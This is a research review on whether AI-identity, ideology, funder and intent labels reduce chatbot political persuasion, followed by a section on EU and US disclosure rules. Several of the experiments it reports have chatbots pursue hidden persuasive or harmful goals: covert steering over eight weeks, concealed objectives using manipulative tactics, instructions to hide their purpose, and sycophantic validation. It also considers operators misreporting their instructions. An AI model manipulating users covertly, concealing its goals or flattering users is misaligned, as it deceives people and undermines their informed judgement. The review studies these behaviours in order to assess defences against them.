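The warning in these results was a paragraph of text shown on its own screen immediately before a single conversation. Between 76% and 80% of participants later correctly identified which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. Far fewer people would notice a small label in an app. If a quarter of users noticed it and reacted as strongly as the participants who remembered the warning, persuasion would fall by about 9% on average.

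### Noticing bias without a warning

An earlier experiment suggests that people who spot a chatbot's bias on their own gain little protection from it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal instructions, conservative instructions or neither. Participants did not know that the chatbot might be biased. In one task they gave their opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

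Participants moved towards the chatbot's side even when it was not their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a biased version said it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets shifted about as much as those of users who did not notice the bias. One reason may be that the bias lay mostly in emphasis. The liberal and conservative versions used similar persuasive techniques, but the conservative one emphasized security more and the liberal one emphasized fairness and equality more. A user who notices a conservative tone still has to work out which considerations are missing.

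The finding is weaker than it looks, however, because only about 100 people detected the bias, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People were also not randomly assigned to notice the bias. The chatbot may have pushed some people harder than others, which would have made them more likely both to notice the bias and to change their minds. That would hide any protection that noticing gave them.

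Fisher and colleagues also found that people who said they knew more about AI than the general population were less affected. This result was statistically significant in only one comparison, among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives tend to support, and borderline in two others. In the flood-barrier study by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, people who said they knew more about AI relied on the assistant more. Neither study randomly assigned anyone to learn about AI.

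The two experiments on political bias are compatible if timing matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people before they heard any arguments and told them that the bias was against their party. The participants in the budget task had to become suspicious while the chatbot was already helping them.

### Fact-checks from left-wing and right-wing chatbots

People may also react differently when a chatbot checks a fact than when it argues for a policy. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-wing outlook, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. The researchers took the outlets' leanings from AllSides.

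Before using each chatbot, participants saw examples of its sources, such as the *Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-wing chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-wing one. Citations appeared in blue or red according to the source's leaning. Participants were not told that the chatbots were partisan, but most correctly worked out which side each one was on, so the list of sources served as an informal ideology disclosure.

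In the first of two studies, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, four true and four false, on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. In the second study, 293 others chose one chatbot and used it to check all eight.

| What the chatbot concluded | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
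| True headline, correctly labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, correctly labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrongly labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, wrongly labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Trust in a headline generally moved in the direction of the chatbot's verdict, whether or not the chatbot shared the user's politics, with one exception. When a true headline was politically distant from the participant, confirmation from an equally distant chatbot raised trust less than confirmation from one that seemed moderate. For example, a liberal reading a true story that helps Republicans would gain less confidence in it from a right-wing chatbot than from a moderate-seeming one. This caution is sensible, since a partisan source has an obvious motive to confirm good news for its own side, but here it made people less trusting of true headlines and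 had no matching benefit for false ones.

Knowing a chatbot's sources also did not protect people from its mistakes. A wrong verdict on a true headline changed trust about as much as a correct one. Both chatbots were right most of the time, so following them usually improved people's judgement. They were accurate partly because the researchers required them to cite dedicated fact-checking organisations where possible, and an assistant without that requirement could do more harm.

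Every participant saw the lists of sources, so the studies can't show how much the lists reduced trust in the verdicts. The lists were also much gentler than a warning that the chatbot is biased against the reader's party. Even after the strong warning about ChatGPT, the chatbot kept 72% of its persuasive power. All three studies are consistent with people still accepting much of what a politically unfriendly chatbot tells them.

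### Sorting users by party

The second study by He and colleagues shows that an ideology disclosure could also change which assistant people use. Given the lists of sources and a free choice, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-wing chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. The moderates may have recognised or respected more of the left-wing chatbot's sources.

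If labels led people to sort themselves in this way, the warnings would mostly reach users who were unlikely to heed them. A "leans right" label makes liberals wary, but most liberals would have chosen another assistant. The remaining users would mainly be conservatives, and in the newsroom experiments people did not discount a source that leaned their own way. Each assistant could then have close to its full influence on an audience that already agreed with it.

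In the experiment, sorting reduced accuracy only slightly. The left-wing chatbot correctly confirmed 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-wing one 80% to 86%, with little difference on false headlines. But the choice was artificial, because participants had only two options, neither of them neutral, which differed in little besides politics. Someone choosing a real assistant also considers its price, its quality and what their employer pays for. Even in the experiment, more than a third of conservatives chose the left-wing chatbot.

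### The developer's name and country

A funder disclosure might influence people through what they think of the company or country behind an assistant. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025, all of whom had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. On a five-point scale, they rated DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, slightly higher than ChatGPT on competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50). DeepSeek's lead was larger on emotional trust, such as willingness to share worries and ideas with it (3.44 against 3.18).

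DeepSeek's advantage depended on how much people trusted their own government's handling of AI. Among those with high trust, emotional trust in DeepSeek averaged 3.68, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT. Among those with low trust, the averages were close, at 3.20 for DeepSeek and 3.11 for ChatGPT. This fits the findings on state-media labels, where people's existing opinion of a country seemed to shape how they reacted to its name.

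The survey can't separate the effect of the developer's name from the effect of the product, though. DeepSeek may write better Chinese, and people in China often need special software to get around the restrictions on ChatGPT. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to put different names on the same chatbot.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told users which country a chatbot came from, rather than its political leaning. In April 2026 they introduced 403 Americans to a chatbot called either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were really GPT-4o. The chatbot then argued against the participant's position on one of two questions: whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or whether social media makes people stupid.

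Before the conversation, participants trusted the Chinese chatbot's good intentions and integrity less, but had no less trust in how well it would work. The conversation then changed minds by about the same amount in both groups. Participants did not argue back more against the Chinese chatbot or concede fewer points to it, and equivalence tests largely supported the conclusion that the label made no meaningful difference. Inattention probably does not explain this, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall what they had seen earlier in the experiment.

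The label may have failed because it gave people no reason to connect the developer with the argument. The introduction described each chatbot as state-of-the-art and did not mention bias. Participants would have had to guess what a Chinese company might gain by persuading Americans that social media is harmless. The party warnings about ChatGPT, by contrast, explained which way the answers would tilt and on what kind of question.

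Liu and colleagues invented both companies, so their experiment tests the effect of a country's name, not a known funder's reputation. No published experiment appears to randomly vary the name of a real funder on an otherwise identical assistant and measure political persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest by giving people facts about Altman, but they presented those facts only together with the warning about slant. Adding the facts and the firmer wording reduced persuasion by a further 0.07 points on the five-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chief executive's politics mattered little, if at all, to people who had just read that the product itself leaned against their own politics.

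### Why tests of slant disagree

Researchers in these experiments either gave a chatbot a political slant or merely said it had one. Labeling a real product would require measuring its slant, and so would enforcing a neutrality rule like the one the United States now applies to AI contractors.

The easiest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a political questionnaire. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reviews research with very different results. In one study, 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of a popular online test. In another, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A third found that when the system prompt gave a model a political character to play, the answers depended on the character rather than the model.

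The result also depends on the comparison group. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models how they would vote on 1,221 bills in Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and asked them 46 questions from a large survey of American voters. On partisan issues, the models looked moderate compared with members of Congress, but all of them fell on the Democratic side compared with ordinary voters. The models' ranking changed too, with GLM 5 Turbo among the most conservative on the bills but among the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE showing the reverse pattern.

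Rewording the survey prompt mattered less. Agreement between the models' answers to different versions was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But several models refused to take a position when the prompt asked them to answer as an AI rather than as a voter.

An overall score can also hide strong views that cancel each other out. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three models before and after the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw versions were mostly near the political centre, and the finished ones were close to strong Democrats. If this pattern is typical, the warning shown to Republicans in the ChatGPT experiment was wrong to attribute the slant to left-leaning training data.

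A second method, which Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used in 2025, asks people to read answers and judge which party the answers favour. This measures what users see. But an assistant could score as perfectly neutral by refusing to answer, and readers' own politics may affect which answers seem slanted to them.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a third method that penalises empty answers. They define the most neutral answer as the one that people on opposite sides of an issue approve of equally, and as much as possible. Suppose one answer gets 65 points out of 100 from both sides and another gets 55 from both. The second is just as balanced, but it isn't the most neutral because both sides prefer the first. An answer that gets 80 from one side and 40 from the other may be the best available for the side that gave it 80, but it isn't neutral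 because the two sides don't approve of it equally.

The researchers tested this on 20 divisive American issues with 7,434 participants. They took questions from Reddit and collected answers from five models. Participants stated their position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Answer | Liberal side of the issue | Conservative side of the issue |
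|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72 | 60 |
| Llama Maverick | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 61 | 60 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give one paragraph to each side | 69 | 68 |

The default answers of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's average was even, partly because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. GPT's two-paragraph answers came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues.

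Approval does not measure accuracy. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, where answers can't be marked right or wrong. On a factual question, the method could penalise a model for telling one side an unwelcome truth. ChatGPT's arguments against economic misconceptions, for example, might well have scored badly with the people who held them.

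All three methods usually treat a model as if it gave everyone the same answer. Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six models in which an invented user first revealed some political views. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position with most users and shifted it towards the user's views. Gemma, a Google model, never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always gives a balanced answer and one that agrees with whichever side the user is on could both average 5.

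### What a label could truthfully say

"This assistant leans left" is too crude for most of these models, because it would be true beside American voters, doubtful beside members of Congress and wrong on some issues. "This assistant is biased against you" is worse, since it would have to change with the reader. The evidence supports narrower statements. For GPT 5.4 and GPT-5.5 respectively, a company could write:

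- "In a 2026 test on 20 US issues, people on the liberal side gave this version's answers an average of 72 out of 100, and people on the conservative side gave them 60. The gap varied by issue."
- "In a 2026 test, this version's answers about abortion shifted towards the views that the user had expressed."

The second would probably tell users more that they didn't already know, because they can't see from a single conversation that another user got a different answer.

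Both labels would need a version and a date. When Timoneda compared two releases of Grok, the newer one no longer adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservatives. Its average position had hardly moved, so a label based on the average would not have shown this change.

A more accurate label may be less effective. The warnings that reduced persuasion gave little evidence and linked the chatbot to the reader's political opponents. A label with two scores and a remark about variation between issues is closer to the general caution, which had no effect. Nobody has tested how users would react to a label this specific.

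It is also unclear how much influence such a label would need to counteract. In a preregistered experiment with 1,523 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues picked the most liberal and most conservative models on four topics and had people discuss a policy with them for three minutes. Models that had no instructions to take a side had no detectable effect on opinions, and the results ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Instructions to argue for one side increased the effect by 10.6 percentage points, so in a single conversation the operator's instructions mattered much more than the model's default leaning. Months of daily use might have an influence that a three-minute conversation can't show.

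## Labels that identify an AI compared with labels that reveal its instructions

If an operator's instructions sway people far more than a model's default leaning does, a notice revealing those instructions should protect users better than a label that only identifies the chatbot as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both on the same chatbot in late July 2026, days before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

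### One chatbot, three notices

The 1,500 British participants each rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign, and then rated the policy again. The researchers had picked policies on which an earlier study found chatbots persuasive, so that there would be a persuasive effect for the notices to reduce. The chatbot's server received no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to it.

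One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner repeated the message above and below the chat. The third group's card had the same text, but also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the opening of its system prompt, and listed the means it would use, such as facts and expert opinions. It also disclosed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. The researchers took the idea from the EU's regulation on political advertising.

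| | No notice | AI-identity label | Label plus intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Correctly recalled the notice | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Said they had talked with an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Used a phrase such as "I disagree" in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

After adjustment for participants' starting opinions, the identity label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a plausible range from −1.97 to 2.08. That range is well within the equivalence test's limit of 3.7 points either way, so any effect was small. Equivalence tests also showed no meaningful change in how warmly participants felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

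The intent disclosure cut persuasion by 6.8 points, or about half. About a fifth of the people who saw it could not recall it afterwards. If it affected only the people who recalled it, it cut persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

These participants were more aware that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them (d = 0.49) and argued back more in their heads (d = 0.31), but they were hardly any angrier. They also stayed in the chat slightly longer than people who saw no notice. These results fit the theory of persuasion knowledge, but the researchers measured awareness and counterarguing after opinions had changed, so they can't show cause and effect.

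It is also unclear which part of the card mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose may be more alarming than learning the purpose itself, and no group was shown only one of these facts. Participants were also not asked to judge individual claims, so the lower persuasion could reflect better judgement or less trust in everything the chatbot wrote.

Disclosing the chatbot's instructions lowered people's opinion of the campaign behind it. Compared with participants who saw only the identity label, those who saw the disclosure rated the campaign's methods about a third of a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more, by a similar amount, with statements such as "an organisation using this approach is untrustworthy". The identity label did not have this effect, so a campaign free to choose would use only that label. The disclosure might damage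 opinions of a health ministry with sound arguments for vaccination as much as those of a lobby group with poor arguments.

### Why the identity label made no difference

The identity label failed even though nearly everyone noticed it. It gave people no new information. Even without the label, 98% of participants said they had talked with an AI, probably because the chatbot's replies were so polished and full of facts.

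But an identity label can have no effect even when it tells people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Only 31% of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written it, compared with 94.6% of those whose label credited an "expert AI model". The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the label changed this by 0.1 points, with a plausible range of just under 2 points either way. It didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The word "expert" may have offset some suspicion, and the data are from 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

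*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from live conversations. A chatbot tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Their confidence in the belief fell by about as much whether the researchers introduced the chatbot as an AI or as an "expert", whom many participants took to be human.

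A reader can weigh an argument about college sport without knowing who wrote it, and the word "AI" doesn't show which way the argument might be slanted. But people treat pictures as evidence that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans on misleading AI-made images from social media. In the first, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the claim behind the image by 0.14 standard deviations.

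Identity labels may also matter when people would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a human, such as a journalist. The groups are less comparable because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they had been talking to a human. If the difference is real, honest labelling would make a chatbot that posed as a journalist less persuasive, and in this case would have left people more confident in a conspiracy theory.

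### Warnings that do not mention this chatbot's instructions

A general warning about AI persuasion may work almost as well as revealing a chatbot's actual instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had chatbots argue with 3,208 Americans in two experiments, one on housing policy and the other on 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also learned which position the chatbot was instructed to argue for.

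Taken together, the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%, and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. The pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with almost 7 for the British intent disclosure. Naming the chatbot's position in the warning made no significant difference. In the second experiment, persuasion fell by 3.5 points when the warning named the position and 3.2 when it did not. That experiment had 1,216 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a further reduction of 2 or 3 points.

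This result seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on ChatGPT's political bias, in which a general caution had no effect. The wording may explain the difference. Their caution described AI as an imperfect tool, while the warning here raised the possibility that someone had set the chatbot up to manipulate the reader.

If general warnings work, a school or browser maker could show them without help from the company that runs the assistant. But the same warning would appear beside honest and manipulative assistants, so users would have no reason to trust one less than the other. A notice showing an assistant's real instructions could help people tell the two apart.

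Some kinds of influence seem to persist even when users are accurately warned about them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. For one group, a banner warned throughout the conversation that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Compared with people who saw no banner, this group trusted the chatbot's morals slightly less (d = −0.18) and found it less objective, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and about as willing to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit from the warning. A plain AI-identity label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

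People who learn that a chatbot is meant to change their minds can look for flaws in its argument. Someone who hears that a quarrel was the other person's fault has less reason to do so. The banner also didn't make people feel less understood or cared for.

### Live notices of manipulation

A card shown before the chat leaves users to spot persuasion themselves once the conversation starts. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that points out persuasion as it happens. They asked 488 Americans to seek a chatbot's advice on a topic they had no firm belief about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

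About half the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupted them to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative and to name the kind of pressure in its latest message. A short tutorial followed. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply classed the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. Users could also open a running summary of the conversation.

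Without DISARM, participants moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (d = −0.84), with a smaller drop in their intention to act on its advice (d = −0.52).

Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. The researchers measured this at the end, after telling everyone about the manipulation, so the drop can't be attributed to the live notices. On one of the four questions, whether AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, trust fell further among people who had used DISARM.

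The difference between 78% and half does not show that live notices work better than a card. DISARM's users faced a compulsory interruption, a tutorial and repeated tags, and the notices described the chatbot's behavior as manipulation, a more serious charge than persuasion. The researchers tested these features only together. They also chose beliefs that had shifted a lot in earlier research.

Few users confronted the chatbot. Users carried on without any pushback in 40% of their messages, disputed what it had written in 28%, and challenged its motives in under 5%. Those who pushed back less tended to move further towards the chatbot's objective, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade push back more.

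### Notices from someone who knows the truth

DISARM could identify each tactic because its interface took its notices from a plan the chatbot wrote before every reply. The plan specified which tactic and hidden incentive the chatbot would use, if any. An outside company would have to infer both from the text of the conversation. Smith and colleagues tried to do so with 100 replies. Two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

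Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had the same advantage, since they controlled the system prompt they quoted. A company writing its own notice could leave out awkward instructions, or train the model to persuade so that the prompt contained none. It could also falsely claim that it had told the assistant to be balanced. Users who believed the claim might argue back less than if they had seen no notice. None of these experiments included an operator that misreports its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge the risk and argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

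The British and DISARM experiments each measured the effect of a notice in a single session, so neither could show whether people would get used to seeing one. DISARM's interruption and tutorial would be especially hard to sustain in an app that people open several times a day.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure a conversation on the chosen subject took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant mostly for their own purposes.

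Researchers built an assistant with common features such as web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their position.

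| Change compared with people who had no such persuasion | Eight weeks of covert steering | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Views on basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for or against $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Feeling that it was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

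One conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of steering. The effect of the covert steering is barely distinguishable from zero, and the difference of one percentage point on the monthly payment could easily be due to chance.

Covert steering had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of the steered group's conversations. After five weeks, a third of that group had seen any mention, so the researchers gave everyone economic news stories and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% of the steered group never encountered the subject.

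The mentions were also weak. The sentences on basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Among people who had at least one persuasive conversation because of the steering, views moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the overt effect. Both models behind the assistant could be more persuasive than this, since they changed views on basic income substantially in a separate test where people set out to discuss it.

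The steered users were a little more likely than the others to find the assistant biased, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it and used it about as much. A company that steered its users harder would probably put more of them off.

Velez and colleagues chose a subject few people have firm views on and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so they would expect even smaller effects on a polarising issue. But they deliberately kept the AI's instructions restrained. A company could also train its model to be more persuasive, bias its choice of sources, or keep steering users for years.

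### How much harm a disclosure could prevent

If an intent disclosure halved persuasion in both settings, as it did in the British experiment, it would prevent a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations in the overt conversation but only 0.017 over eight weeks of ordinary use. On the question about $1,500 a month, those shifts are roughly ten percentage points and half a point, respectively. A half-point shift could decide a close election if a widely used assistant steered everyone in the same direction, but few individual users would benefit much from reading the notice.

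If basic income comes up in 3.4% of conversations, a permanent banner about it would also appear in 28 irrelevant conversations for every relevant one, and people would soon learn to ignore it. A notice that appeared only when the assistant raised the subject would avoid this. But DISARM's classifier failed, which suggests that an outsider could not yet trigger such a notice reliably, at least for subtle tactics.

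An intent disclosure is more useful when the whole purpose of the conversation is persuasion, as with a campaign's own chatbot, or when users bring up the subject themselves. Users seldom bring up elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

Covert political steering was limited by how few opportunities the assistant had for it, but a person who asks which camera to buy gives it one directly. "Sponsored" labels have had only a weak effect on shopping choices, so a notice quoting the assistant's instructions to push particular products would be worth testing.

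## What current and proposed rules require, and what a label could achieve

Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to give the kind of notice that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A bill in the US Congress would make companies disclose payments that influence an assistant's answers. Under an existing US government rule about political slant, information goes to the officials who buy AI systems, not to the public.

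| Rule | What it discloses | To whom | Who vouches for it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | That the user is dealing with an AI | Users | The chatbot's provider, supervised by regulators | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | That a payment influenced the response | Users | The company that runs the chatbot | Bill, in committee in late August 2026 |
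| Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04 | How the vendor built and tested the model | Federal agencies that buy AI | Mostly the vendor | In force; the memo expires in December 2027 |

### Article 50 and its code of practice

In July 2026 the EU postponed large parts of the AI Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, moved to December 2027, but the chatbot notice that Article 50 requires kept its original date. The only delay within Article 50 gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, which users don't normally see, to the content they generate.

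Breaking the rule can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The EU's AI Office supervises most assistants whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most of the others.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough to tell users they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI is not enough. Riskier uses, such as financial or health advice, are likely to need reminders, and a chatbot must always disclose that it is an AI when a user asks.

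According to the guidelines, the purpose is to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. An identity label is poorly suited to this when users already know they are dealing with an AI, as nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did. The Commission argues that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, so it lets providers omit the notice only when there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI. This is a good argument for labelling a telephone line with a human-sounding voice, but a much weaker one for labelling an app that people open to talk to an AI.

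One part of the guidelines resembles funder disclosure. An AI agent, an assistant that carries out tasks such as booking tables or negotiating contracts, should disclose whom it is acting for. A restaurant would then learn which customer the agent represents. This provision probably doesn't oblige an assistant to tell its own user that an airline pays for its recommendations, since the examples concern agents carrying out someone's instructions. The guidelines are also not binding, and Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI.

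The code of practice that accompanies Article 50 has two parts, one on marking AI-generated content and the other on labelling deepfakes and certain published texts (European Audiovisual Observatory, *IRIS 2026-6*, 2026). Neither part covers the chatbot notice. Companies sign the code voluntarily. Regulators will check signatories against its measures and may count compliance in their favour when setting fines, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). Companies that don't sign must show that they have taken equivalent measures.

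Hidden payments can still break other EU laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content, and a later amendment bans undisclosed payments for a higher ranking in search results. It is less clear whether either ban covers a chatbot's recommendations. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) points out that content with a correct AI label can still mislead consumers unlawfully, for example by falsely suggesting that a celebrity has endorsed a product.

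### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in late August. At that point, the legislation tracker PolicySoup (2026) listed it as H.R. 10146 and showed that it had been referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which had not acted on it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

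The bill would apply to chatbots and AI search summaries with more than 50,000 monthly users. Companies would have to disclose when a response:

- mentions or recommends a product, service or organisation because of a commercial arrangement
- gives general advice that such an arrangement has influenced, including by leaving out a brand
- draws on a system prompt, a document source or extra training data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement
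- contains an affiliate link or referral code

The notice would have to be visible without scrolling and appear no later than the content it concerns. It would stay attached if users saved or shared the conversation. Users could ask whether any response had been subject to a commercial arrangement, and companies could not instruct an assistant to deny one. Each company would keep an internal register of its arrangements. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and injured users could sue for their losses or for up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

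These triggers include omissions and paid instructions, which an ordinary "Sponsored" label on a product mention would miss. But the notice could be vague. The bill would require it to identify the nature of the relationship, such as "paid promotion" or "affiliate partnership", but doesn't expressly require the sponsor's name. The Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026) gives the example of medical information that favours a drug because of a commercial relationship. A patient could read about three drugs, see the words "includes a paid promotion", and not learn which manufacturer had paid.

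The third trigger may also be too broad. AI companies buy licences to use newspaper articles in their answers. Read literally, the bill would require a notice on any answer that drew on such an article, because a third party provided the source under a commercial arrangement that influenced the content. If users saw the same notice on licensed news and on paid drug recommendations, they would have little reason to be more careful about the recommendations.

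However, the bill does not cover influence that involves no third party. Microsoft could steer Copilot's users to its own pages without showing a notice. The bill would probably require disclosure if a lobby group paid an operator to argue against drinks taxes, but it would not if a campaign ran its own persuasive chatbot, as in the British experiment.

### Executive Order 14319 and the neutrality memo

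President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and purchasing, issued memo M-26-04, which explains how to apply the order. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the memo's exemptions include national security systems and models acquired under free, open-source licences.

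The neutrality principle has an exception that comes close to ideology disclosure. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's purchasing officers, states that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs "unless prompted or readily accessible to the end user".

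The first half of the exception lets an official ask for the conservative case for a tax cut and get it. The second half seems to let a developer build in a political judgment if users can easily find out about it, so disclosure could replace neutrality. The letter does not define "readily accessible". A notice beside the answer would surely qualify, but a developer might argue that a paragraph in a technical document also qualifies.

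The contract clause attached to the letter is stricter. It requires neutral answers unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it omits the second half of the exception. A contractor bound by it therefore probably could not comply just by disclosing a slant.

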